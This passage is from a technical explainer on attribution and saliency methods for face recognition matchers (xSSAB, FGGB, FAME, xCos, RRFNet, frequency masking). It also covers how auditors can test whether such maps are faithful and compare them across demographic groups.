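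*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduces xSSAB, a method that splits the score into two parts before sending it back. It first scales both templates to length 1, so that the score is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. A product is an argument for a match if it is at least the threshold divided by the number of products, and an argument against if it is smaller. For Ana's templates *a* and *b*, the products are 0.32, 0.08, 0.32 and −0.08, which add up to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.40, each product's share is 0.10. The first and third products are arguments for a match, and the second and fourth are arguments against, even though the second raises the score.

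xSSAB then calculates a gradient for each side. For photograph *A*, with template *a* scaled to length 1, a threshold *T* and *N* numbers in the template, the supporting part is

$$G_{+}=\frac{\partial}{\partial A}\sum_{n\,:\,a_nb_n\,\ge\,T/N} a_n\,b_n$$

with *b* held fixed, and *G*<sub>−</sub> is the same for the remaining products. The method drops the signs of both gradients, averages each over the red, green and blue channels, subtracts the opposing map from the supporting one, and blurs the result. In Huber and colleagues' test this took about a quarter of a second per pair, compared with twelve seconds for xFace on the same machine.

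The map therefore depends on the threshold. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.20, the equal share would fall to 0.05, and the second product would switch from opposing the match to supporting it, even though the photographs, the network and the score were unchanged. This is reasonable if the map is meant to explain a decision and not just a score, but it means an auditor has to use the operator's own threshold.

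xSSAB also throws away information that would be useful in an audit of skin tone. The gradient at a pixel on Ana's cheek has a separate value for red, green and blue, and the sign of each shows whether more of that colour would raise or lower the score. After the method has dropped the signs and averaged the colours, the map can show that the cheek mattered but not whether lighter or redder skin would have scored higher.

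Gradients of this kind tend to be noisy, because they can fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the image, or nearly vanish on the way back through the network. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, try to solve this by sending back each number in the template separately. Their method, FGGB, produces one gradient map *G<sup>k</sup>* for each number, scales all of these maps to the same overall strength, and combines them:

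$$S_A=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|G^k|}{\|G^k\|}\left(w_k-\frac{T}{N}\right),\qquad w_k=\frac{a_k\,b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The positive values of *S<sub>A</sub>* form the similarity map and the negative values form the dissimilarity map. For Ana's pair, the terms in brackets are 0.22, −0.02, 0.22 and −0.18. The second number, which xSSAB counts wholly against the match, now has almost no effect. This seems better, since its product falls just short of its share.

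The four terms add up to 0.24, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. A pair that matches easily will therefore have mostly positive weights and may have little or nothing in its dissimilarity map. Zhang and Günther, who wrote their own version of FGGB, found largely empty dissimilarity maps for genuine pairs and attributed this to the method's sensitivity to the threshold.

Scaling the maps to equal strength may also make weak influences look stronger than they are, because a template number that barely responds to any pixel gets as strong a map as one that responds a great deal. An auditor needs the network's weights to calculate the gradients, even though Lu and colleagues call FGGB model-agnostic and it works with several network designs.

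Both xSSAB and FGGB describe how the score responds to very small changes in the photograph. A score might hardly change if the fringe were slightly lighter but fall sharply if the fringe were removed. A gradient map would then show little there, while a masking map would show a lot, so the two kinds of map can disagree without either being wrong.

### Activation maps and FAME

A typical face network turns the crop into a small grid, often 7 by 7, before it produces the template. Each position in the grid holds several hundred numbers, called activations, and taking the same one of these numbers from every position gives an activation map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, combine such maps to explain a classifier:

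$$L=\sum_k w_k A_k$$

Here *A<sub>k</sub>* is an activation map and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight, which Score-CAM finds by running the network forward and measuring how strongly the map supports the chosen class. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

A matcher has no chosen class. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (Fu and Damer, 2022) applied Score-CAM to single photographs, using the last grid before the template in two ArcFace matchers. Each map explains one template rather than a comparison, so Ana's map would be the same whether the system compared her with Bea or with another photograph of herself. It could show at most which parts of her face the network responds to in general, not why she matched Bea.

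Grad-CAM, an older method, weights the activation maps by gradients. Lu and colleagues adapted it to comparisons by using the gradient of the similarity score instead of that of a class probability. Zhang and Günther argue that Grad-CAM is still poorly suited to face networks. It averages its weights over the whole grid, which makes sense for a classifier that also averages over the grid before producing its output. Face matchers generally keep the positions separate when they produce the template, so the same activation can count differently at the mouth and at the forehead.

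Enlarging the grid causes a more serious problem. In a 112-pixel crop, each position of a 7-by-7 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and the enlarged map is accurate only if the activation at each position came from its square. Zhang and Günther tested this by changing a photograph's pixels step by step to remove the activation at one position, and recording which pixels had changed. In a fairly shallow face network, the changed pixels lay roughly in the matching square. In two deeper networks, the activation in the top row came from the centre of the face. An enlarged map could therefore show a bright band over the hair when the information had come from the eyes or nose, and an auditor would wrongly report that the network relies on hairstyle.

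FAME, which Zhang and Günther published in May 2026, avoids the enlargement by working on the pixels directly. The name stands for Feature Activation Map Explanation, but when FAME explains a face comparison it uses no activation map. It keeps one template fixed and repeatedly changes the other photograph *x* so as to lower the score *s*:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\frac{g}{\max|g|},\qquad g=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

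The step size η is 1/255 of the brightness range, so the most influential pixel changes by one brightness level per step. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the altered photograph and the original, converts it to grey, blurs it, and scales it so that the highest value is 1. The brightest areas had to change most to make the two faces less similar. For a dissimilarity map, FAME raises the similarity score instead.

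Unlike Fu and Damer's maps, this method explains a comparison. It also needs no threshold or black squares. But it began as an adversarial attack, which alters a picture to make a network give the wrong answer. The pixel changes that most easily lower a score may have little to do with how people's appearance varies, so a bright patch over the hair doesn't show that a haircut would lower the score.

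FAME's dissimilarity maps are hard to interpret. Raising and lowering the score both start from the same gradient, with opposite signs, and the map ignores signs, so the similarity and dissimilarity maps would normally be identical after one step. They can differ only because later steps start from different altered photographs. Zhang and Günther doubt that a dissimilar region is always meaningful, since people find it hard to say which parts of two different faces should be the most dissimilar. They concentrate on the similarity maps and acknowledge that 500 steps make the method relatively slow.

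### Matchers designed to be readable

All of these methods try to explain a matcher after someone has trained it. Another approach is to design the matcher so that its score is a sum of local parts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *xCos*, add a module that keeps the positions in the internal grid separate and produces two maps. One contains the cosine similarity *S<sub>ij</sub>* between the two faces at each position, and the other contains a weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* for that position. The overall score is

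$$s=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,S_{ij}$$

A position with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.02 adds 0.018 to the score, while one with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.10 adds 0.05. Computing the score also produces the map, so there is no need to estimate it afterwards.

However, developers have to train the module along with a particular matcher. When Huber and colleagues attached a published xCos module, trained for ArcFace, to a different matcher, the equal error rate was about 25%, compared with at most 0.5% for the ordinary matchers in the same study. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

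The positions in xCos's grid are also less local than they look. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* that the network can still use the whole image when it computes each one. The similarity at the mouth may therefore depend partly on the hair. Enlarged activation maps can mislead for the same reason.

Ozturk and colleagues prevent this by cutting up the photograph before it enters the network. Their RRFNet-28 takes 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, passes each through the same network separately, and averages the 33 results to produce the template. Because the template is an average, the score is exactly a sum over pairs of patches:

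$$s(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\left\|\sum_i f_i^A\right\|\,\left\|\sum_j f_j^B\right\|}$$

where *f<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>* is the list of 512 numbers for patch *i* of photograph *A*, and *K* is the number of patches. With 33 patches there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs. If there were only a forehead patch and a mouth patch in each photograph, a score of 0.43 might consist of 0.25 for the two foreheads, 0.10 for the two mouths, 0.05 for Ana's forehead with Bea's mouth and 0.03 for the reverse. Ana's forehead would account for 0.30 of the score.

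The restriction lowers accuracy very little. With the same training photographs and a similar network, RRFNet-28 averaged 95.07% over seven standard tests, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace. A version with five patches of 56 by 56 pixels reached 95.69% with its best training settings.

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the score, they don't show what the score would be if part of a face changed. In the example above, changing Ana's forehead wouldn't necessarily leave a score of 0.13, because the new forehead would make its own contribution and change the lengths in the denominator. A patch's closest match is also often in a different position on the other face. In genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs, only 46% of patches were most similar to the patch in the same position. In a test that compared frontal faces with profiles, 20% were.

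RRFNet also never receives the four 28-pixel corners of the crop, which make up a quarter of its area. In a separate experiment, Ozturk and colleagues trained networks on single patches. A top corner patch alone gave the right answer for 82% of LFW pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The same patch did no better than guessing on Eclipse, a test with large variations in lighting. Hair or background in the corners can therefore help to identify people in some collections, but the experiment does not show whether a matcher given the whole face relies on them.

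For an auditor, the main limitation of both designs is that they can explain only their own comparisons. If a police force's existing software confuses Ana with Bea, running RRFNet on their photographs won't show why, because RRFNet might give the pair a high score for different reasons, or not match them at all.

### Removing fine or coarse detail

The broad shading of a face and its fine texture, such as wrinkles and single hairs, may occupy the same pixels, so a map of image locations can't show which of them a matcher uses. Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, separate the two by treating a photograph as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that repeat a few times across the picture, and high frequencies are narrow waves that carry fine detail. In a crop 112 pixels wide, a wave of frequency 1 completes one cycle across the picture, while a wave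 of frequency 28 repeats every four pixels.

The discrete Fourier transform converts the *n* by *n* pixel values *I*(*x*, *y*) into the strength of each wave:

$$F(k,l)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,y}I(x,y)\,(\cos\theta-i\sin\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi(kx+ly)}{n}$$

where the sum runs over all the pixels and *i* is the square root of −1.

With frequency zero at the centre of the grid, Huber and Damer remove a band *B*, between frequencies *b* and *t*, by setting those waves to zero:

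$$F_B(k,l)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } b<\sqrt{k^2+l^2}\le t\\ F(k,l) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then turn the result back into a photograph. They do this to both photographs, *I* and *J*, so that neither contains the band, and measure its influence as the change in the score:

$$h_B=\left|\,s(I,J)-s(I_B,J_B)\,\right|$$

After repeating this for every band, they divide each influence by the total so that the influences add up to 1, and draw them as a bar chart. A second chart keeps each influence's sign to show whether removing the band raised or lowered the score.

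In Huber and Damer's example pairs, frequencies from 1 to 28 had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had little. Removing a frequency band lowered the score of genuine pairs and mostly raised that of impostor pairs. When they shrank the photographs to a quarter of their width and enlarged them again, which destroys fine detail, the influence moved further towards the low frequencies, as one would expect.

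Dividing each change by the total makes it easier to compare the shapes of charts for different pairs, but it hides how much the scores changed. Suppose that removing three bands in turn changes the score of a genuine pair by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the score of an impostor pair by 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002. Both charts would show 60%, 30% and 10%, although the impostor pair's changes are probably too small to matter. An auditor should report the raw changes alongside the chart.

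In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) use the method to compare ethnic groups. They warn that a matcher may behave unusually on photographs missing one band of detail because its training included nothing like them. The same is true of a face with black squares on it.

Frequency masking can't replace a test of skin tone. Huber and Damer leave frequency zero in place because it holds the average brightness of the picture, so their chart can't show the effect of making the whole photograph lighter or darker. They also remove the same band from the red, green and blue channels together, so a change in the score can't be traced to one colour. If low frequencies matter, the reason could be the shading of the cheeks, the outline of the hair or the contrast between the face and a pale wall.

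The table lists what an auditor needs to use each method and what the method can identify. "Scores only" means the auditor can submit altered photographs and read the resulting scores, without access to the network's weights.

| Method | Needs | Explains | Can name | Cannot name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | Scores only | A comparison | A place, and roughly how far covering it moves the score | The colour or style of what was covered |
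| CorrRISE | Scores only | A comparison | A place whose visibility goes with higher or lower scores | The size of the effect, a colour or a style |
| xSSAB and FGGB | Weights and a threshold | A comparison | A place where small changes affect the score | Whether lighter, darker or redder would score higher; a style |
| Score-CAM on one photograph | Weights | One template | An approximate place, unreliable in deep networks | Why two faces matched, a colour or a style |
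| FAME | Weights | A comparison | A place that has to change to lower the score | A colour, or a realistic change of style |
| xCos | Its own trained module | Its own comparisons | A position in the grid, though other regions may affect it | A colour, a style, or anything about another matcher |
| RRFNet | Its own trained network | Its own comparisons | A pair of patches and their exact share of the score | A colour, a style, or anything about another matcher |
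| Frequency masking | Scores only | A comparison | A band of coarse or fine detail | A place, a colour or a style |

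## Checking whether a map can be believed

Each of these methods will produce a map for any pair of photographs, so getting a map is no evidence that it is accurate. A map is faithful if it matches what the matcher uses, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. The two are easy to confuse with faces, because alignment puts the eyes, nose and mouth in much the same place in every crop. A program that coloured in the middle of the picture without running a matcher would therefore produce plausible maps.

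Judging maps by plausibility is especially risky in an audit. If a matcher relies on the background, a faithful map will look wrong, and an auditor who picks the tool with the most plausible maps may pick one that fails to reveal this reliance. Zhang and Günther prefer FAME's maps partly because they fit intuition better than CorrRISE's, which often highlight the background. They may well be right about the matchers they tested.

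### Scrambling the weights

The easiest test is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and check that the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. If the map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

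Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps from two other methods stayed almost the same, however much of the network was scrambled. These methods were Guided Backprop, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

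An auditor should compare the maps numerically, because judging them by eye is unreliable. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over a series of pictures between a blank one and the original. In one test, its map still showed a recognisable bird after researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network's layers. They measured the change with rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers if they kept the signs of the map's values, but much of the similarity remained if they dropped them. xSSAB drops the signs of its gradients, so an auditor should test its maps in that form.

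Lu and colleagues ran this check on a face matcher. When they gave its network random weights and applied CorrRISE, the maps were meaningless, whereas the trained network's maps had been sensible. They show the two sets side by side but don't measure how similar they are. CorrRISE needs only the matcher's scores, but the check requires a network whose weights the auditor can randomize, so an auditor of a commercial product would have to run the check on an open matcher instead.

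*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the pictures and the task. Guided Backprop passed when each picture contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. When a picture contains a single object, as a face crop does, even a good method has little chance of showing a difference, because the trained and scrambled networks may both respond mainly to that object. A failure on faces is therefore a reason to investigate further. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, since a map with the order of importance exactly reversed would also pass.

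### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests check whether a map ranks the right pixels first. In the deletion test, the tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the matcher again, removes some more, and continues until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blank picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under the curve. With *n* equal steps and a score of *q<sub>k</sub>* after step *k*, it is

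$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{q_0+q_n}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}q_k\right)$$

Suppose an auditor tests, in four steps, a map of Ana's genuine pair, which scores 0.64. For simplicity, a blank picture scores zero here, though a real matcher may score it differently.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, in the map's order | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.215 |
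| Deletion, in random order | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Insertion, in the map's order | 0 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.435 |
| Insertion, in random order | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The map does better than chance on both tests. We need the random rows to interpret 0.215, because any order of removal eventually destroys the face. *Found in Translation* (2025), a study that hides named parts of the face one after another, also uses a random order as its lower bound.

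Ozturk and colleagues ran both tests on genuine pairs and tracked the similarity score. The table gives their results for the LFW news photographs and for CFP-FP, which pairs a frontal face with one in profile. Lower values are better for deletion, and higher values are better for insertion.

| Map | Matcher | LFW deletion | LFW insertion | CFP-FP deletion | CFP-FP insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
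| Random | ArcFace | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| xSSAB | ArcFace | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.588 |
| xFace | ArcFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 0.262 | 0.805 |
| xCos | Its own | 0.250 | 0.647 | 0.354 | 0.532 |
| RRFNet-28 | Its own | 0.199 | 0.822 | 0.166 | 0.852 |

xSSAB beats the random map on deletion but not on insertion, so an auditor who ran only one of the tests could come away with the wrong impression. xFace does well on average, but Ozturk and colleagues found individual pairs for which its scores fell to chance level. An auditor who wants to explain one disputed match should therefore test the map of that pair and not rely on the method's average.

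RRFNet has the best scores, but it explains a different matcher than xFace and xSSAB do here. Some of its advantage may come from how its network responds to missing pixels, and the only random baseline in the comparison is for ArcFace.

Zhang and Günther track the share of correct decisions across a whole test set instead of the similarity score, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Ozturk and colleagues. On frontal and profile faces, with their deepest network, FAME scored 55.8% on deletion and 96.2% on insertion, CorrRISE 56.3% and 96.1%, FGGB 58.7% and 90.9%, and Grad-CAM 74.9% and 85.2%. Grad-CAM is clearly worse than the others, which fits the objections to using it on face networks. The results give little reason to choose between FAME and CorrRISE. They differ by half a point or less here, and on photographs from distant surveillance cameras CorrRISE did slightly better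 on deletion and FAME on insertion.

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE ranked first of nine methods on similarity maps but last of four on dissimilarity maps, where its deletion score on LFW was 79.6%, against 45.0% for FGGB. They tested similarity maps on genuine pairs and dissimilarity maps on impostor pairs. An auditor who wants to explain errors usually needs the similarity map of an impostor pair that the system wrongly matched, or the dissimilarity map of a genuine pair that it wrongly rejected. Good scores on the published tests may not carry over to those maps.

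Both tests also use only the map's ranking of the pixels. If a map gave the hair twice the credit it should, without changing that ranking, its scores would stay the same. An auditor who wants to report that hair received 30% of the credit needs other evidence for that number.

### What masking does to a face

A tester who removes part of a photograph has to fill the gap, usually with black or grey. Training photographs seldom include faces with black holes in them, so the matcher's response to such a picture may have little to do with its response to ordinary ones. This is the main weakness of masking, and it affects both the maps that masking produces and the deletion and insertion tests. When covering Bea's fringe lowers a score from 0.43 to 0.36, the drop might come from losing the fringe or from adding a black square. Masks can also raise a score, which is why CorrRISE covers only one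 photograph of a pair at a time.

Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by masking. CorrRISE marks a pixel as important if masking it tends to lower the score, and the deletion test then rates a map highly if masking its top pixels lowers the score. A good result shows that the map predicts the effect of masking, but not that it predicts the effect of a real change in appearance, such as a haircut.

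Blurring a region avoids the hard edges, and there is some evidence that it gives better maps. Williford and colleagues tried blurred and grey fillings in one of their methods and got better results with blurring. But blurring can't remove skin tone, because a blurred cheek is about as light or dark as it was. It also leaves much of the colour and outline of a large area of hair.

Another remedy is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with realistic content. The result looks like a face, so it is closer to the images the matcher was trained on. However, the generator can reconstruct a missing eye from the remaining one, which restores much of the information the tester meant to remove. The content it invents also affects the score. If it replaces Bea's fringe with a bare forehead, the change in score reflects both the loss of the fringe and the details of the new forehead.

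Developers can instead make masked faces familiar by including them in training. Ozturk and colleagues masked 40% of the patches when they trained their most accurate version of RRFNet, which did about 0.2 percentage points better than the same design without masking. An auditor can't do this to a matcher already in service, and retraining it would produce a different matcher anyway.

No way of filling a masked region is neutral, so it makes sense to try several. If blacking out the forehead lowers the score by 0.07, but blurring or inpainting it lowers the score by only 0.01, most of the effect probably comes from the black square. If all three lower the score by about 0.06, the forehead itself very likely matters.

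### The inpainting game

A more direct way to test a map is to build a case in which the answer is known. Williford and colleagues did this in their "inpainting game". For example, the tester takes two photographs of Ana and uses inpainting to change her nose in a copy of the second. If the matcher treats the altered copy as another person, only the nose can explain why it rates the first photograph as closer to the second than to the copy. The attribution tool receives all three pictures and has to mark the responsible pixels in the first.

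The testers keep back a version of the first photograph with the same new nose. They copy the marked pixels from it into the original and check whether the matcher now identifies the result as the altered person. This is fairer than counting how many marked pixels lie on the nose, because some parts of a nose matter more than others. The testers also measure false alarms, the share of unaltered pixels that the tool marked.

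One test set started with 561 images of 95 people and used inpainting to alter eight regions of the face, including the nose, the mouth, each eye, the eyebrows, and the cheeks and jaw. This gave 3,648 sets of three pictures. Most were unusable because the matcher did not treat the altered face as a new person. For a matcher built on the ResNet-101 network, only 543 sets (15%) from 84 people remained. Inpainting one part of a face often changes a matcher's decision very little, so it removes less information than it appears to.

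The researchers compared five methods on three matchers. Excitation backprop (EBP) traces the network's output back through its positive connections. Contrastive EBP discards what the two identities have in common, and a truncated version keeps only the strongest parts of the map. Subtree EBP, one of two new methods, starts from the points inside the network that most affect the three-way comparison and combines their maps. DISE, the other new method, covers small patches at random, mostly in areas of the face that EBP marks as important. The table shows how often each method changed the identity, for two of the matchers and two false alarm rates.

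| Method | ResNet-101, 1% false alarms | ResNet-101, 5% | LightCNN, 1% | LightCNN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 58.7% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% | 12.1% | 52.6% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7% | 58.2% | 13.5% | 55.7% |

The 5% columns make the methods look better than they are. If a nose fills 8% of a crop, wrongly marking 5% of the rest covers an area more than half the size of the nose. At the stricter rate, even the best method failed more than half the time. The best method also depends on the matcher, with DISE ahead on ResNet-101 and Subtree EBP ahead on LightCNN.

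Neighbouring features were sometimes hard to separate. In tests on ResNet-101 where the eyebrows had been changed, DISE succeeded in 72.3% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate, while Subtree EBP succeeded in 6.5%. At a 5% false alarm rate, they succeeded in 98.1% and 94.2%. Williford and colleagues explain that Subtree EBP can't represent the eyebrows independently of the eyes. An auditor could have similar trouble separating a fringe from the forehead beneath it.

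None of the game's eight regions is hair, skin tone or background, which are the features this kind of audit most needs to test. DISE concentrates its masks on the half of the picture that EBP ranks higher, to avoid covering background that the researchers regard as unimportant. This probably helps it score well in the game, where the answer always lies on the face, but it would make it much harder to detect a matcher that relies on the background. Williford and colleagues also found no evidence in their maps of ordinary photographs that matchers use scars or moles. The game never altered a mole, so it can't show whether their tools would have found one.

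### Pasting in the cause of an error

Lu and colleagues object that the inpainting game takes too much effort because someone has to alter thousands of images. Huber and colleagues built a simpler benchmark, Patch-LFW, that comes closer to what an auditor needs because it creates errors with known causes. They pasted 27 small squares into one photograph of each LFW pair. In genuine pairs, the squares came from a picture of someone else, which caused false non-matches. In impostor pairs, the squares came from the other photograph in the pair, which caused false matches.

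The tester then restores the original pixels wherever the map marks them as responsible for the errors, 5% of the crop at a time. The faster the errors disappear, the better the map. The restored pixels come from the same photograph, so this step adds no black patches, although the squares leave visible seams. The 27 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, cover roughly two-fifths of the crop, so the test is better at showing whether a map finds widespread foreign material than whether it can find one small cause.

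Huber and colleagues report that their own method, xSSAB, balances speed and quality better than xFace and xCos. In the insertion tests by Ozturk and colleagues, xSSAB did no better than random. The two tests use different pictures and change them in different ways, and neither result shows whether xSSAB is faithful in general. An auditor should choose the test that most resembles the error under investigation.

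### Planting a shortcut

In the inpainting game and Patch-LFW, testers know what they changed in the pictures, but not what the matcher generally relies on. They can control that too by training a network to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the answer switched to that class. They required the answer to switch more than 85% of the time for a network with the shortcut and less than 10% of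 the time for a normal one.

When a network relies on a tag in the picture, the correct map gives all the credit to the tag. The researchers measured how closely real maps resembled this tag-only map, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and above 0.75 means high. For hand X-rays, maps from four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, but still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when it did not. With dog breeds, plain gradient maps were closer to the tag-only map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the normal network relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

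The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The maps lowered people's ratings, but not enough for them to reject the classifier. Warning people about possible shortcuts beforehand did not change the median for SmoothGrad. Only people who had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects the output, rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

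Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can help confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, provided the test pictures contain it. An auditor who suspects that a face recognition system relies on fringes should therefore examine pairs with fringes. Browsing maps of randomly chosen pairs is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measure, showing that in one of their examples maps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 against the correct answer. They instead trained a second classifier to predict from a map whether the network behind it used a shortcut. They trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and tested it on the rest.

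With Integrated Gradients maps, the second classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection, it did almost as well with pictures that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the planted class, although people could see nothing obviously unusual in the maps for those pictures. This is good evidence that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but an auditor can't easily use it. The second classifier had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the shortcut it was looking for, so the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense.

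*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives a simpler example of maps that still highlight a shortcut's location when the shortcut is absent. A classifier learned to associate a small white square in the top left corner with the label "automobile". When the square was present, the brightest point fell on it in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. Without the square, the brightest point still fell on the empty corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. An unexplained bright spot in the same place on many maps is therefore worth investigating.

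Looking at many maps together makes such patterns easier to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that sorts maps into clusters so that a person can inspect each cluster for an odd strategy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the credit within each labelled part of an image. This method found planted shortcuts even when they occurred in only a small share of the images. For faces, the parts could be hair, forehead, cheeks and background.

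In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. To test whether a hair-colour classifier uses signs of gender, they train one comparison network on gender-balanced data and another to predict gender. They then rank image regions by importance for each of the three networks. If the classifier's ranking is closer to the gender network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the classifier probably uses a shortcut. The method can detect cues that people can't see, but the auditor must first name and label the attribute and have suitable training data. Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

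These experiments all used classifiers. Some researchers have trained a matcher without photographs of one ethnic group, but this creates a gap in accuracy, with no specific feature for a map to highlight. A developer could plant such a feature by adding a small coloured mark to the training photographs, with a different colour for each group of identities. If putting Ana's colour on Bea's photograph raised the pair's similarity score from 0.16 to 0.50, that would show the matcher relies on the mark, and a faithful similarity map should highlight it. Repeating the test with the colour spread thinly over the whole face would show whether the tool has any chance of detecting reliance on skin tone.

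## Comparing maps between demographic groups

Unlike a tester who has planted a coloured mark, an auditor studying a gap between real demographic groups doesn't know in advance what a faithful map should highlight. A map of one false match between two Black women explains only that pair, so to learn about a group, the auditor has to combine thousands of maps and compare the result with another group's.

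### From single maps to a group difference

Averaging maps makes sense only if the same position in every map refers to the same part of the face. The usual five-point alignment partly lines up facial features, but they still shift when people turn their heads or open their mouths. In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) fit a three-dimensional mesh to each face, cover one small patch at a time, and plot the network's loss of confidence at the matching point on a standard frontal face. Darkening the areas highlighted by the averaged map reduced confidence more than darkening those highlighted by maps averaged after ordinary alignment or no alignment. The main pattern was clear after 100 random photographs, and the average hardly changed after 1,000.

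The mesh covers only the face, so this method is of little use for finding reliance on hair or background. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, instead use software that labels every pixel as one of 19 regions, including hair, skin, neck, clothing and background. For photograph *i* and region *r*, they calculate

$$R_{i,r}=\frac{\sum_{x,y}G_i(x,y)\,M_{i,r}(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y}M_{i,r}(x,y)}$$

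where *G<sub>i</sub>* is the attribution map and *M<sub>i,r</sub>* is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. They then average over all the photographs that contain the region.

The average credit per pixel can be misleading when regions differ in size between groups. Suppose hair covers 1,000 pixels of a typical man's crop with an average credit of 0.2, and 4,000 pixels of a typical woman's crop with an average credit of 0.1. Hair then gets half as much credit per pixel for women but twice as much in total (400 versus 200). An auditor who wants to know how much hair matters should report both figures.

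Fu and Damer compare groups pixel by pixel. If *a<sub>k</sub>* is the map of photograph *k* and group *g* has *N* photographs, the group's average map and its variation map are

$$\bar a_g(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_k(x,y),\qquad v_g(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(a_k(x,y)-\bar a_g(x,y)\bigr)^2}$$

The second is the standard deviation at each pixel. They subtract the variation map of a reference group and drop the sign:

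$$D(x,y)=\left|\,v_g(x,y)-v_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\,\right|$$

Two groups can have the same average but differ in variation. Suppose the forehead has a value of 0.5 in every map of one group, while in a second group it has a value of 0.2 in half the maps and 0.8 in the other half. Both averages are 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0 and 0.3, so *D* is 0.3. This might mean that the network treats foreheads less consistently in the second group, or merely that half the people in that group have a fringe.

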